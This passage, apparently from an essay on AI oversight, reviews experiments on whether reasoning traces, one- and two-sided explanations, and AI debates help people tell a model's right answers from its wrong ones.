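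Some people saw only R1's answer. Others also saw R1's full trace, a summary of it, an explanation of why the answer was right, or an explanation of why it might be right and why it might be wrong. The table shows how often people accepted R1's answers. The difference between the first two columns measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
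|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Explanation for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong. Their figures support part of this, since people accepted the most wrong answers with the one-sided explanation and the fewest with the two-sided one. But people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than those who were given no explanation, and no more wrong ones. They also told right from wrong as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation.

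The paper measures "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that two-sided explanations make people more cautious than it is evidence that traces mislead them. Each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points between two versions could easily be due to chance.

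After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the traces. Yet the traces were at least part of the process that produced R1's answers, while the one-sided explanations were written by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had seen only the question and R1's answer, not its reasoning.

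People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often in the second case (66.7% versus 55.8%). Perhaps some traces contained visible confusion, and people rightly treated it as a reason to doubt the answer, as Kim and colleagues' participants did with contradictions. A tidy explanation written afterwards removes such signs, and a summary probably removes many of them.

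### Arguments on both sides

The opposing half of a two-sided explanation can offer little evidence against the answer. In one problem from the experiment, R1 correctly calculated the value of an integral. The case against its answer listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as forgetting a factor of ½, without showing that R1 had made any of them. A reader who can't do the calculation learns only that mistakes are possible, which is true of every problem. This may be why two-sided explanations made people more sceptical in general, so that they accepted fewer right answers than people who saw only the case in favour.

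Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that people checking facts relied too much on a language model's explanation when it was wrong. They relied on it less when the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, but they did not clearly do better than people who read passages from a search engine.

In a debate experiment, two debaters defend different answers to a question about a long story they have both read, and each can respond to the other. The judge has not read the story and sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Software checks that the quotations are genuine. The experimenters create this information gap on purpose, to test whether a person can get the truth from advisers who know more than she does and may be arguing for a false answer.

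Early results with written arguments were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people read arguments for two competing answers, followed by a round of counter-arguments, but people did about as well without any of them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested longer debates between humans, with a judge who could respond to them. It compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debate worked better when the debaters were more skilful, but consultancy worked worse with more skilful consultants because nobody contradicted them.

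In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters were language models, arguing about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor the arguments. Debate also raised the accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate, whereas persuasive explanations usually make people less accurate. A debater defending the truth can quote the passage that settles the question, which the opponent then has to explain away.

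The advantage of debate seems to depend on the debaters having something to quote. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. When the models could choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how an assistant normally works, judges accepted the wrong answer less often after a debate than after a consultancy.

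For the doctor, the nearest equivalent would be two models that have read the patient's full record, one arguing for antibiotic A and the other for B, each quoting lines she can look up. She would learn little about how either model works, but she might well learn that a laboratory result from last year counts against A, because quoting it would help the case for B. Neither model could include what only she knows about the patient.
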